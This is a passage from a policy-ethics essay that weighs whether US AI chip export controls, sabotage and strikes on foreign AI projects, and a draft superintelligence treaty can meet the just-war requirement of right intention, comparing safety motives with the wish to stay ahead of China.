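For any given rate of Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead, but Huang argues that controls raise that rate. In the most extreme version of this argument, Chinese production would succeed only under strict controls, and the American advantage in 2030 would be about fivefold under either policy. Rhodium also expects China to keep pursuing self-reliance if American policy remains a muddle between strict and loose controls, so looser controls may not make China much more dependent on the United States.

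Strict controls would still make a difference before 2030. Rhodium estimates that they would raise the American advantage to twelvefold in 2027, compared with a peak of sevenfold under regulated access. People who expect full recursive self-improvement within a few years therefore have a reason to want strict controls even if Huang is right about Chinese production. A temporary advantage is worth less to people who expect slower progress, and they have more reason to care whether China ends the decade with a chip industry that American controls can't reach.

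## Do the arguments for and against requiring right intention apply to AI controls?

Refusing to sell chips is not an invasion, so it may seem odd to judge it by rules for war. Philosophers have faced the same problem with economic sanctions, in which a state cuts off trade or finance because of someone else's political behaviour. Some apply the just-war conditions almost unchanged, and require the state to intend to achieve its just cause. *When Are Economic Sanctions Morally Justified*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), also lists right intention, slightly adapted, among the criteria people might use. Other philosophers object that sanctions are a refusal to trade, which usually needs no justification, while the shooting and bombing involved in war always need a strong one. There seems to be no detailed published work on whether the just-war conditions apply to AI controls.

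The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* distinguishes sanctions that put economic pressure on a government from those that directly deny it resources. Pressure works only if the government changes its mind, but denial, which is how chip controls mostly work, can succeed against its will. The article also warns that states often pursue several objectives at once and that the stated ones are not always the true ones, so mixed motives are as normal in sanctions as in war.

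In *An Ethics of Sanctions*, Ladurner (2023) concludes that we cannot judge sanctions good or bad by intention alone, partly because Russia and Western states have different moral codes. Just-war theorists already accept that we cannot judge wars by intention alone.

### From refusing to sell to bombing data centres

AI controls range from ordinary trade policy to acts of war. In order of severity, a state might:

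1. refuse to sell its own chips or software
2. stop companies in other countries from selling theirs
3. sabotage foreign AI projects, for instance by corrupting a model while it is in training
4. bomb data centres or the power stations that supply them.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces American controls from chips in 2022 to licences for named models in 2026. In these controls, the United States has used only the two mildest measures.

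Refusing to sell a chip usually kills no one, so one of the best grounds for the necessity view, that people have a right not to be killed with bad intentions, usually doesn't apply. Trade restrictions can kill if they cut off a whole economy. UNICEF estimated that the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s led to the deaths of 500,000 young children, and although later surveys cast serious doubt on that figure, the hardship was real. A shortage of AI chips might delay a hospital's research, but it is unlikely to starve anyone.

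The irrelevance view fits many refusals to sell. Suppose a pharmacist refuses to sell poison to a customer who has talked about killing his brother. She has always disliked the customer and enjoys sending him away. She still did the right thing, and her bad motives would not have justified selling him the poison.

But the reason for a refusal can make it wrong, even when nobody uses force. A landlord with no duty to let his spare room still wrongs an applicant if he turns her away because of her religion. Someone who holds the necessity view could say the same about a chip ban motivated by hostility to Chinese people. A Yale scholar comes close to this charge in *Export Control as National Security Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, writing that techno-nationalists seek safety from a technology "not by restricting its harmful use but by restricting its users".

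Critics can make that complaint without knowing what officials feel. If a rule denies chips to a careful laboratory in Shanghai but lets a reckless one in Texas buy them without limit, critics can object to the rule itself. The government could fairly answer that it can inspect the laboratory in Texas but not the one in Shanghai, provided it does inspect the one in Texas.

Stopping third countries from selling affects people who threaten nobody. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American chip controls rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which take part because they share American worries about China and value their alliances. As long as they agree freely, each is only refusing to sell its own goods. Buyers elsewhere have less say. Some are in countries that the United States restricts only because, as *International Security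 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes, it fears that their chips will end up in Chinese hands.

A university in one of those countries may have to wait for chips or do without. It gets something in return if the controls make a global catastrophe less likely, but if they only preserve the American lead, it is worse off for someone else's benefit. The controls' actual effect on the danger is what matters to the university, and American officials could be entirely sincere and still be wrong about that effect.

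### A danger without a crime

In a humanitarian emergency, someone is killing people or is about to. A company in Shenzhen that trains a large model commits no crime by doing so, and companies in California do the same thing. Grotius held that fear of a neighbour's power alone does not justify war, so he would not have let a state attack a rival merely for getting better at AI.

Grotius was thinking of dangers that come from hostile rulers, though. Some AI researchers fear a catastrophe that nobody intends, in which developers lose control of a system. A closer comparison is a nuclear reactor with a failing cooling system, just across the border from a large town. The engineers mean no harm, but the townspeople can demand that they shut it down. If the engineers refuse and a meltdown is near, the town's government may have a just cause for shutting the reactor down by force, even if nobody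 has committed a crime.

The lack of a crime matters more when deciding whom a state may hurt. Soldiers who take part in a massacre have made themselves liable to attack, but a technician working at a data centre has not. If a strike on the building kills her, she is like a bystander killed by a stray bomb in a humanitarian war, and anyone who thinks bad intentions further wrong that bystander must think the same about her. The necessity view therefore applies to strikes about as well as it applies to wars, even if it has little bearing on most refusals to sell.

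The harm from AI is also uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

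With stakes this high, the argument from the victims becomes stronger. A control that cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average, and it would be hard to tell those people that the state should have done nothing because it also wanted to win the AI race. But the same calculation would seem to permit bombing a city for a one-point reduction. Nobody can confirm that a strike would reduce the risk by that much, whereas refugees and journalists can confirm that a massacre is happening. The government making the estimate may also be the one that gains from the strike.

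This shows that estimates from a government with a stake in the outcome deserve little weight by themselves, and that a government needs much better evidence to justify sabotage or strikes than to justify refusing to sell. It doesn't show that a selfish motive makes a control wrong.

### Surviving and staying ahead

Humanitarian intervention protects foreigners, so an intervener could in principle have nothing at stake, but every government has a stake in preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill its own citizens along with everyone else. If the right intention requirement excluded every kind of self-interest, it would rule out all AI controls aimed at preventing such a catastrophe, including a treaty that every country had signed. A sensible version of the requirement has to distinguish a state's interest in surviving from its interest in staying ahead of other states.

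Everyone can share an interest in survival, since a control that reduces the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% would benefit people in Chengdu as much as people in Chicago. But rivals can't share an interest in staying ahead, because when the American lead grows from six months to twelve, China falls six months further behind. Grynaviski's test is whether the people to be protected could endorse the intervener's motives. By that test, people in China could endorse the American wish to survive but not the wish to keep them behind. People in Japan might endorse both.

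Governments often describe staying ahead as a matter of survival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten a state's survival. The rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. If they are right, a government that fears being left behind also fears for its survival.

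Wanting to avoid domination is still different from wanting to dominate, because two rivals can both avoid domination if neither gets far ahead, but they cannot both dominate. One could test which a government wants by asking whether it would accept parity if it were confident that parity would last. In practice no government has that confidence, so even one that only wants to be safe will want a lead, and its rival will see that lead as an attempt to dominate.

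Wanting to stay ahead can also make a government more willing to risk everyone's survival. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and his co-authors, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Wanting to survive doesn't make a government more willing to take that risk unless it believes that coming second would be as bad as extinction.

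### Sabotage and strikes

*Superintelligence Strategy* also contains the best-known account of the severe measures. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will try to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance. A state would start with espionage, then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of its data centres. If that failed, it might turn to missiles, though they think this would probably be unnecessary. Because each side expects the other to do this, neither dares to race for a monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

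They mainly describe what states have reason to do, but they also want to keep the standoff stable. They recommend better cyberweapons, so that nobody needs to use missiles, and building data centres far from cities, so that fewer people die if there is a missile strike. They also recommend inspections that could show a rival that a data centre is only running everyday services.

A state that cared only about itself might still sabotage a reckless project and save everyone, much as Vietnam ended the Khmer Rouge's killing while securing its own border. On the irrelevance view, the sabotage could be permissible because it saved everyone. But the same incentives would lead a state to sabotage a safe project that was about to give its owner a monopoly. That sabotage would risk war just as much, even though the project posed much less danger to the rest of the world.

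Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

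Multiplying these gives about 25%. Delaney adds that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. If China were instead willing to limit its own AI in return, the two countries could more easily agree to slow down.

So a state's conduct at home affects whether sabotage abroad is permissible, even for someone who ignores intentions. If a state sabotages a rival's AI development while racing to build AI itself, war is more likely, which makes the sabotage harder to justify as proportionate. But war is more likely because the rival infers what the saboteur is trying to do and reacts to it, so the saboteur's aim still matters indirectly. States that intervene against a regime committing massacres seldom have to worry about this in the same way, because the regime will fight them whatever their aims are.

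In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that tries to set the limits in advance. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. Article 12, "Protective Actions", would let a member use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb AI hardware on credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try other steps, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

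The article also requires the member's action to be "strictly limited to preventing ASI development or deployment" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The member may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing the regime or pursuing broader military objectives, and may not occupy territory permanently. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. The treaty's executive council then reviews the action.

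These limits resemble those that Vitoria set for the Spaniards and that the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty set for humanitarian interveners. They govern aims, not motives, so a member that wants to see its rival humiliated could still comply. The list of forbidden pretexts doesn't include gaining a technological lead. That omission matters less under this treaty than it would elsewhere, because the member's own developers are under the same limits and can't use the time to pull ahead unless the member cheats.

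The review is a weaker safeguard. The council's first members would be the United States and China, the two countries most capable of carrying out such an attack, so one of them would often be judging its own attack. The promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action would bind only members of the treaty.

### Two controls compared

Suppose the officials of a leading state sincerely fear a catastrophe but also want to keep their lead, and they can choose between two policies. Control A denies advanced chips to the state's rival and leaves the state's own laboratories unrestricted. Control B caps AI development in both countries, and inspectors check that both comply.

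The draft treaty shows what B might involve. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a quarter of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

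The different strengths of the necessity view give these results:

| What right intention requires | Control A | Control B |
|---|---|---|
| No self-interest of any kind | Fails | Fails, because the state wants to survive |
| No self-interest except in surviving | Fails | Passes if the state really gives up its lead |
| Protection would be reason enough without the lead | Unclear | Passes, because the state gives up its lead |
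| Protection comes first when the aims conflict | Fails if laboratories at home take risks to stay ahead | Passes while the state obeys its own cap |
| Protection is one of the real aims | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone protected could accept the aims | Fails, because people in the rival country could not | Passes |

B does well here because the state proposing it is ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty, and a government that accepts such a loss is probably not acting to preserve the lead. A state that was behind would have a selfish reason to propose the same caps, since they would stop the leader from getting further ahead. The text of a control is therefore not enough to establish whether the state proposing it has a right intention.

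On the irrelevance view, the table doesn't matter. One should ask how far each control reduces the danger and at what cost, and A may do badly on that test even if the officials behind it are saints. Suppose that laboratories in each country have a 10% chance of losing control of an AI system and causing a global catastrophe, and that the two chances are independent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risks combine:

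| Policy | Risk from home laboratories | Risk from the rival's | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| A halves the rival's risk | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| A leads the rival to cut corners | 10% | 12% | 20.8% |
| B halves both risks | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| A, and home laboratories use their lead to be careful | 4% | 5% | 8.8% |

Even if A stopped the rival's AI programme completely, the 10% risk from the laboratories at home would remain, which is slightly more than the total risk under B. Theorists of humanitarian intervention have had little reason to consider this problem, because an intervener that stops a massacre abroad is seldom carrying out a similar one at home. The state can't excuse its own laboratories by appealing to national defence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that no such goal could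 justify developing AI that escaped human control and caused human extinction.

A can also make the rival more dangerous. A laboratory with few chips may skip safety tests to save computing power. It may also learn to get more out of the chips it has, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article arguing that controls may be speeding up Chinese progress in this way. More efficient methods would also make a later version of B harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and developers could train it without any monitoring. Their treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips.

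Still, A is not wrong just because B would be better. A state can impose A alone, whereas B needs the rival's agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither country yet has the political will for it. If A cut the total risk from 19% to 14.5% and killed nobody, most people who hold the irrelevance view would permit it. They would also ask why the state didn't limit its own laboratories, which it can do without anyone's permission.

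B could fail the same test even if it were well intended. It would deprive people of useful AI, perhaps for decades, and governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers. If the true risk of catastrophe were one in a million, these harms would be too great to justify it. If inspectors could not detect secret projects, the caps would mainly restrain honest countries.

### Is a lead a means to safety?

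In the last row of the table of invented risks, A does better than B because the leading state's laboratories use their advantage to be careful. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for competing with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could give up part of its lead to spend more time on safety, and then oversee an international safety regime from its position of strength. Amodei's argument for slowing AI while keeping chip controls relies on the same idea.

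If that is the plan, the wish to stay ahead looks more like a means to the protective aim than a rival to it, as bombing was NATO's means of getting the Kosovars home. The reasoning also closely resembles Tesón's "grand rationale" for the Iraq war, in which one powerful country makes itself safer through a policy it expects to benefit everyone. Nardin objected that this rationale shifted concern from the people in danger to the intervener's own security and put the United States in charge of the international order.

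His worry about whose security counts is much weaker when applied to an American lead in AI. Americans could have been safe while Iraqis suffered, so a war fought for American security might have stopped short of helping Iraqis. But human extinction would kill Americans along with everyone else, so as long as the United States pursues its lead in order to survive, it has a reason to make AI safe for everyone. The objection becomes stronger if the lead also serves to make the United States richer or more powerful, because giving up part of the lead for safety would then sometimes mean giving up something else Americans want.

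Nardin's complaint about who is in charge applies in full. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, American officials would decide how much risk the world should run, when to slow down and what safety rules China must accept. Even if they decided well, people in other countries would have no say in a decision that could kill them. The complaint would hold even if those officials had no selfish motives.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work anyway. They point out that it assumes China will not start a preventive war to stop the United States from winning, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. The plan also assumes that the government would use its lead for safety, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what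 people intend. Racing to build the lead leaves everyone less time for safety research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* similarly describes countries that drop safety rules to stay ahead as accepting permanent risks in return for temporary benefits.

Someone who defends keeping the lead can reply that somebody will be ahead whether or not anyone deserves to be. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the leader stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The world's safety would then depend on how careful that company was. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a country with a large advantage in AI could also make preventive war less likely by giving its rivals more confidence that it would not trample them. On this view, the world is safest if a careful country is comfortably ahead and can convince others that it will behave well.

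Like Amodei's argument, this reply works only if the leader is more careful. China could make the same argument for its own lead. If both countries act on it, neither gains a comfortable margin, and both spend the time they wanted for safety on keeping up with each other. The argument can therefore justify a lead only for a country that has already bound itself to use that lead for safety. Amodei's version comes closer to meeting this condition than Aschenbrenner's, because Amodei proposes legal speed limits that would apply to American companies while they are still ahead. If Congress passed such limits, it would be much harder to argue that the chip controls served only American power. Nardin could still object that Americans alone would decide when it was safe to speed up again.

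## What would show that an AI control serves safety?

Suppose a restaurant owner reports a competitor's kitchen to the health inspector. He may fear that the competitor will poison someone, or he may want the competitor's customers. He would make the report in either case, so we learn little about his purpose from it. We would learn more from whether he lets the inspector into his own kitchen.

The evidence view faces the same difficulty with AI controls. A government that feared an AI catastrophe would want to slow Chinese developers, and so would one that only wanted to stay ahead of them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats the American restrictions of 2022 to 2024 as containment, and notes that they made AI development in China more costly and uncertain. A sincere safety policy would have done that too. Refusing to sell chips, like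 a president's speech about saving lives, is evidence of a purpose only if a government with other purposes would be less likely to do it.

### Features that could tell the purposes apart

There seems to be no established list of features on which the two purposes differ, but these seven are a reasonable start:

| Feature | What a safety purpose predicts | What a wish to stay ahead predicts | US record up to December 2026 |
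|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on laboratories at home | As strict as the limits abroad | Few or none | A voluntary accord, but no federal speed limit; fear of being overtaken could also explain this |
| Inspection | Countries that accept it can buy chips | Accepting it is not enough | Checks on military use and resale, not on AI safety; fits military security |
| Payment | Does not make a dangerous sale acceptable | Does not make up for a smaller lead | Sales allowed for a share of the proceeds; fits revenue better than either purpose |
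| Target | Dangerous projects, whoever runs them | The rival's projects, however careful | Mostly the buyer's nationality, with thresholds for computing power; mixed |
| Safety research | Shared with the rival | Kept back if it also improves models | Steps towards a hotline for AI incidents; weak evidence of a safety purpose |
| End condition | A safety milestone | None, or one that preserves the lead | No safety milestone; one rule suspended for a trade truce |
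| Negotiation | An offer to ease controls in return for limits on both sides | Talks, but no such offer | Talks on AI, but concessions on controls only for trade; mixed |

The table includes safety research because a method for keeping AI under control protects Americans even when a Chinese laboratory uses it. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model a better product, so a government in a race might want to keep the method secret.

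American officials have most consistently given military security as the reason for the restrictions. A government that feared the Chinese army would restrict buyers by nationality, as would one that wanted to stay ahead, and neither would lift the restrictions because a laboratory in Shanghai had passed a safety inspection. The table therefore separates safety from the other purposes better than it separates military security from a wish to stay ahead.

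### Reading the American record

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text asks for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but leaves the companies to police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

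A government that wanted only to win would set no speed limit on AI development at home, but neither might a frightened one that expected to be overtaken if it slowed down alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of AI pauses, finds that domestic speed limits can even raise the risk to the whole world. The lack of an American speed limit is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith.

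That excuse does not cover measures that barely slow anyone down. A law requiring companies to report accidents, or to let inspectors see their safety tests, would reduce the American lead very little. A government seriously worried about losing control of AI would want such a law even in the middle of a race. So relying on a voluntary accord is stronger evidence against a safety purpose than failing to limit the pace of AI development.

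American support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is also hard to reconcile with a fear of misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the administration's AI Action Plan supports these models while calling for stronger enforcement of chip controls. A hacker in any country can use a downloaded model without buying an advanced chip. Officials might reply that today's open models are not dangerous enough to restrict, but they would then need to say when a model would become so.

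The November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold for computing power, which is a rough measure of how dangerous a project could be. But the rule also sorts customers by where they are headquartered, so it restricts a careful Chinese company but not a careless American one. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict advanced chips only for countries that stayed outside it, which would give China a way to qualify. A proposal in Carnegie Endowment (2025) would keep country tiers and treat India, Israel and Poland better because they are major partners, a reason that has more to do with alliances than with AI safety.

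To buy H200s, Chinese companies have to show that they have adequate security procedures and will not use the chips for military purposes, according to a Reuters report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. These requirements make sense for a government worried about the Chinese army, but meeting them doesn't show that a buyer could keep control of an advanced model.

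Taking a share of the revenue from chip sales to China fits neither of the main purposes, and it doesn't make the chips any safer there. In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) objects that the levy does nothing for security and confuses security aims with trade aims. The 25% arrangement for the H200 followed in December, and FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls it a "pay-to-play scheme".

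But the sales also count against the theory that the United States simply wants the largest possible lead. The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the sales contradict the administration's goal of technological pre-eminence, and Rendall and colleagues take them as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. The administration also hoped to keep China "hooked" on American technology. Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, considers this hope incompatible with Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

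When Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, the Commerce Department had issued some licences for H200s, but reportedly none of the chips had reached China. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes the lack of shipments to Chinese restrictions on buying them. The lack of shipments is therefore evidence of China's purposes rather than America's, which have to be judged from the licences.

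Some of the seven rows overlap as evidence. A rule that sorts buyers by nationality will usually also lack an exemption for safe buyers, so the rows on targets and inspection partly record the same fact. Even allowing for this, the record looks more like a military security policy that trade and revenue concerns have repeatedly interrupted than a policy designed mainly to prevent anyone from losing control of AI.

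### Whose purpose is it?

Some of the inconsistency arises because departments want different things from the controls, and Congress has its own reasons. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes a long bipartisan consensus that chip limits were essential to America's technological edge, until the Trump administration upended that consensus. Feith (2026) told the Senate in June that computing power was likely the "decisive factor" in the competition with China.

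Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, opposed the H200 sales on military grounds, warning Congress that they would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" (quoted in Tech Policy Press). Wilkins (2026), in *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, argues that "national security" is a vague phrase that hides an effort to protect an American-led economic order. But Pottinger named nuclear weapons design, cyberwarfare and autonomous drones, which are specific enough to check. With so many people involved, it is best to apply the table to one measure at a time and ask who wrote it.

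Anthropic has accepted some limits before any law required them. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's second essay, that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to the first row of the table, a company that cares about safety would accept such limits, though the waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The company's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news, so the announcement may have cost its owners very little.

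Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who both run companies that compete with Anthropic, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. They had little reason to welcome it if slowing down would help only Anthropic. Their response is slight evidence against the theory that the plan is merely a way to protect the leader, although praising a plan is much easier than following it.

None of this shows why the government restricts chips. Officials could adopt a sincere company's proposal in order to beat China, or a self-serving company's proposal because they feared AI.

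### How trade law judges a purpose from a design

Trade courts have long had to decide whether a government is protecting the public or its own industry. The main agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets members restrict trade to protect human life or health, or to conserve natural resources. But they may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where conditions are the same, or use the exception as a "disguised restriction on international trade".

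The WTO's judges apply this rule mostly by looking at how a measure works. In 1998 they considered an American ban on shrimp from countries whose trawlers did not protect sea turtles. They accepted that the ban served conservation, but ruled against the United States because it had negotiated seriously with only some exporting countries and had in effect required them all to copy its own programme. The United States then offered talks to the countries it had neglected and accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well. In 2001 the judges approved the revised ban.

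China lost a similar case, brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan, at the WTO in 2014. China had limited exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and said it was conserving them. The WTO panel concluded that the quotas served industrial policy, because China had not imposed a comparable burden on its own manufacturers. The panel did not have to find out what Chinese officials privately wanted.

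A court could ask the same questions about an AI control: whether domestic laboratories face similar limits, whether a foreign laboratory can qualify by being equally safe, and whether the government tried to negotiate first. It would be worse at judging how dangerous an AI system is. Trade judges can hear expert witnesses, but AI researchers disagree far more about the risk of catastrophe than biologists do about whether nets drown turtles.

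The larger obstacle is that the United States defends its chip controls as national security measures, which a separate exception covers. That exception allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war, other international emergencies and trade that supplies a foreign army. The United States has long argued that this leaves the decision entirely to the member. A panel rejected that view in a 2019 case about Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. It held that judges can check whether the circumstances exist, that a member must state its security interests in good faith, and that the measure must be at least a plausible way to protect them.

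Russia won under that test. The United States lost in December 2022, when panels found that its steel and aluminium tariffs did not respond to any international emergency. The United States rejected the rulings. China began a WTO dispute over the chip controls the same month.

A ban on selling tennis shoes in the name of defence would fail the good-faith test, but a ban on AI chips would probably pass. Armies use AI, so the connection with security is plausible even if officials care mostly about the commercial lead. So a government that says it is protecting human life faces harder questions about its own laboratories than one that says it is protecting national security. This gives governments a reason to call a safety measure a security measure, and makes official explanations less useful as evidence.

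A ruling might also have no effect. The WTO's appeals court stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing it.

### Accountability before and after force

A trade dispute would be far too slow to deal with sabotage or air strikes, and the penalties would be far too small. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane discussed preventive force in general, meaning force aimed at a danger that is not yet imminent. Writing after the invasion of Iraq, they argued that such force could be justified only within institutions that hold states to account.

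Under their proposal, a state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to an impartial inquiry after the attack. If the inquiry found that the danger had not been real or that the force had been excessive, the attackers would face penalties, such as compensation. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under similar rules.

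Agreeing to the inquiry would itself be evidence of the state's purpose. A government that knows its intelligence is weak, or that plans to stay for the oil, has more to lose from investigators than an honest government does. In an AI case, investigators could check how large the training run was, what safety tests the developers had done, whether the attacker had warned them first, and whether the attacker's own laboratories had used the delay to get ahead.

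Investigators could not so easily establish that a missile strike on a half-trained AI model had been necessary. In Iraq, they could look for stockpiles of weapons and report that there were none. But if a missile destroys a model before training ends, nobody can examine the finished model to see whether it would have escaped. Investigators could at most ask whether the fear was reasonable on the evidence available.

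The states most capable of such an attack would also be hard to punish, because the United States, China and Russia can all veto Security Council resolutions. A coalition of democracies would avoid the Chinese veto, but China would have little reason to trust the coalition's verdict on an American strike.

### How could a leading state show that its aims are limited?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest consider a related problem, in which the United States is about to get AI so powerful that it could threaten other countries' survival. Its rivals might start a war to prevent this, so it wants to convince them that it will leave them alone. A common answer in international relations is to send a costly signal, an action that a state with bad aims would lose too much by taking.

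Patell and Guest use a simple mathematical model to show why a leading state cannot prove its restraint here by accepting a loss in advance. Suppose the leading state would lose 10 units in a war, and dominating its rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The rival will attack unless the leader accepts some loss now. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would also get to dominate its rival. The aggressive state will therefore accept any loss that the restrained state would.

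Suppose instead that the leader faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. If that penalty exceeds the 50 units that domination is worth, even an aggressive leader will keep the promise. The rival can then rely on the promise without ever learning which kind of leader it is dealing with.

Such a penalty is hard to arrange because powerful AI might make a country so rich and strong that a fine or a damaged reputation would no longer matter to it. A government's aims can also change, either because voters replace its leaders or because power changes its current ones.

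Patell and Guest suggest combining many partial measures, including diplomacy, more power for Congress over first strikes, and written rules requiring American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. They also suggest, more speculatively, that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They admit the US government is very unlikely to accept anything like this today. But they think less would be enough if rivals are unsure whether AI could give anyone such power, or whether the United States would abuse it.

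The model is about how the United States would use AI, not export controls, but it helps to sort the evidence about controls. Nvidia's lost sales in China are a cost paid in advance. A government that wanted to dominate China would willingly let Nvidia bear that cost, so the lost sales do not show that the controls are about safety. A binding limit on American laboratories is more informative because it reduces the American lead. But a later government could repeal it. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after the Biden administration published it.

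### Chip restrictions as leverage for an agreement

The most direct test of a government's purpose might be what it would accept in exchange for easing the controls. Salib (2026), writing with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to encourage a deal, summarized in the subtitle as "Trade Throttling for Pacing", in which China gets relief from the restrictions and both countries slow down.

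This gives the controls a possible end, which Amodei's "holding the line" does not. It also asks the United States to give up something that a government bent on staying ahead would want to keep. But the threat to restrict chips proves nothing by itself, since such a government would make it too. The evidence would come from the terms the United States proposed. If American negotiators offered to lift the controls in return for limits that both sides could check, that would be hard to explain as a bid for dominance, but a demand that China stop while American companies carried on would not be.

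American columnists and officials may sincerely want less than this. A Townhall column (2026) recommends competing without restraint on chips and models, tightening export controls, and cooperating only on dangers that cross borders. A government with these mixed aims would set up an accident hotline and leave the export controls unchanged, which is close to what the United States has done.

Refusing to negotiate also has more than one explanation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) warns that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. Someone who believed this could reject a treaty out of concern for safety. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is much less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to agree in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons. The Center for American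 Progress responds to such worries by arguing that a deal needs mutual self-interest, not mutual trust.

Verification would make that reply more convincing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company has built a very powerful AI system, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war. To avoid war, the two countries agree to let China check that American development is moving slowly. Most of the inspectors' work would be in the United States, because most of the chips are there. If an American government accepted such an arrangement without the threat of war, that would be strong evidence that it cared more about safety than about its lead.

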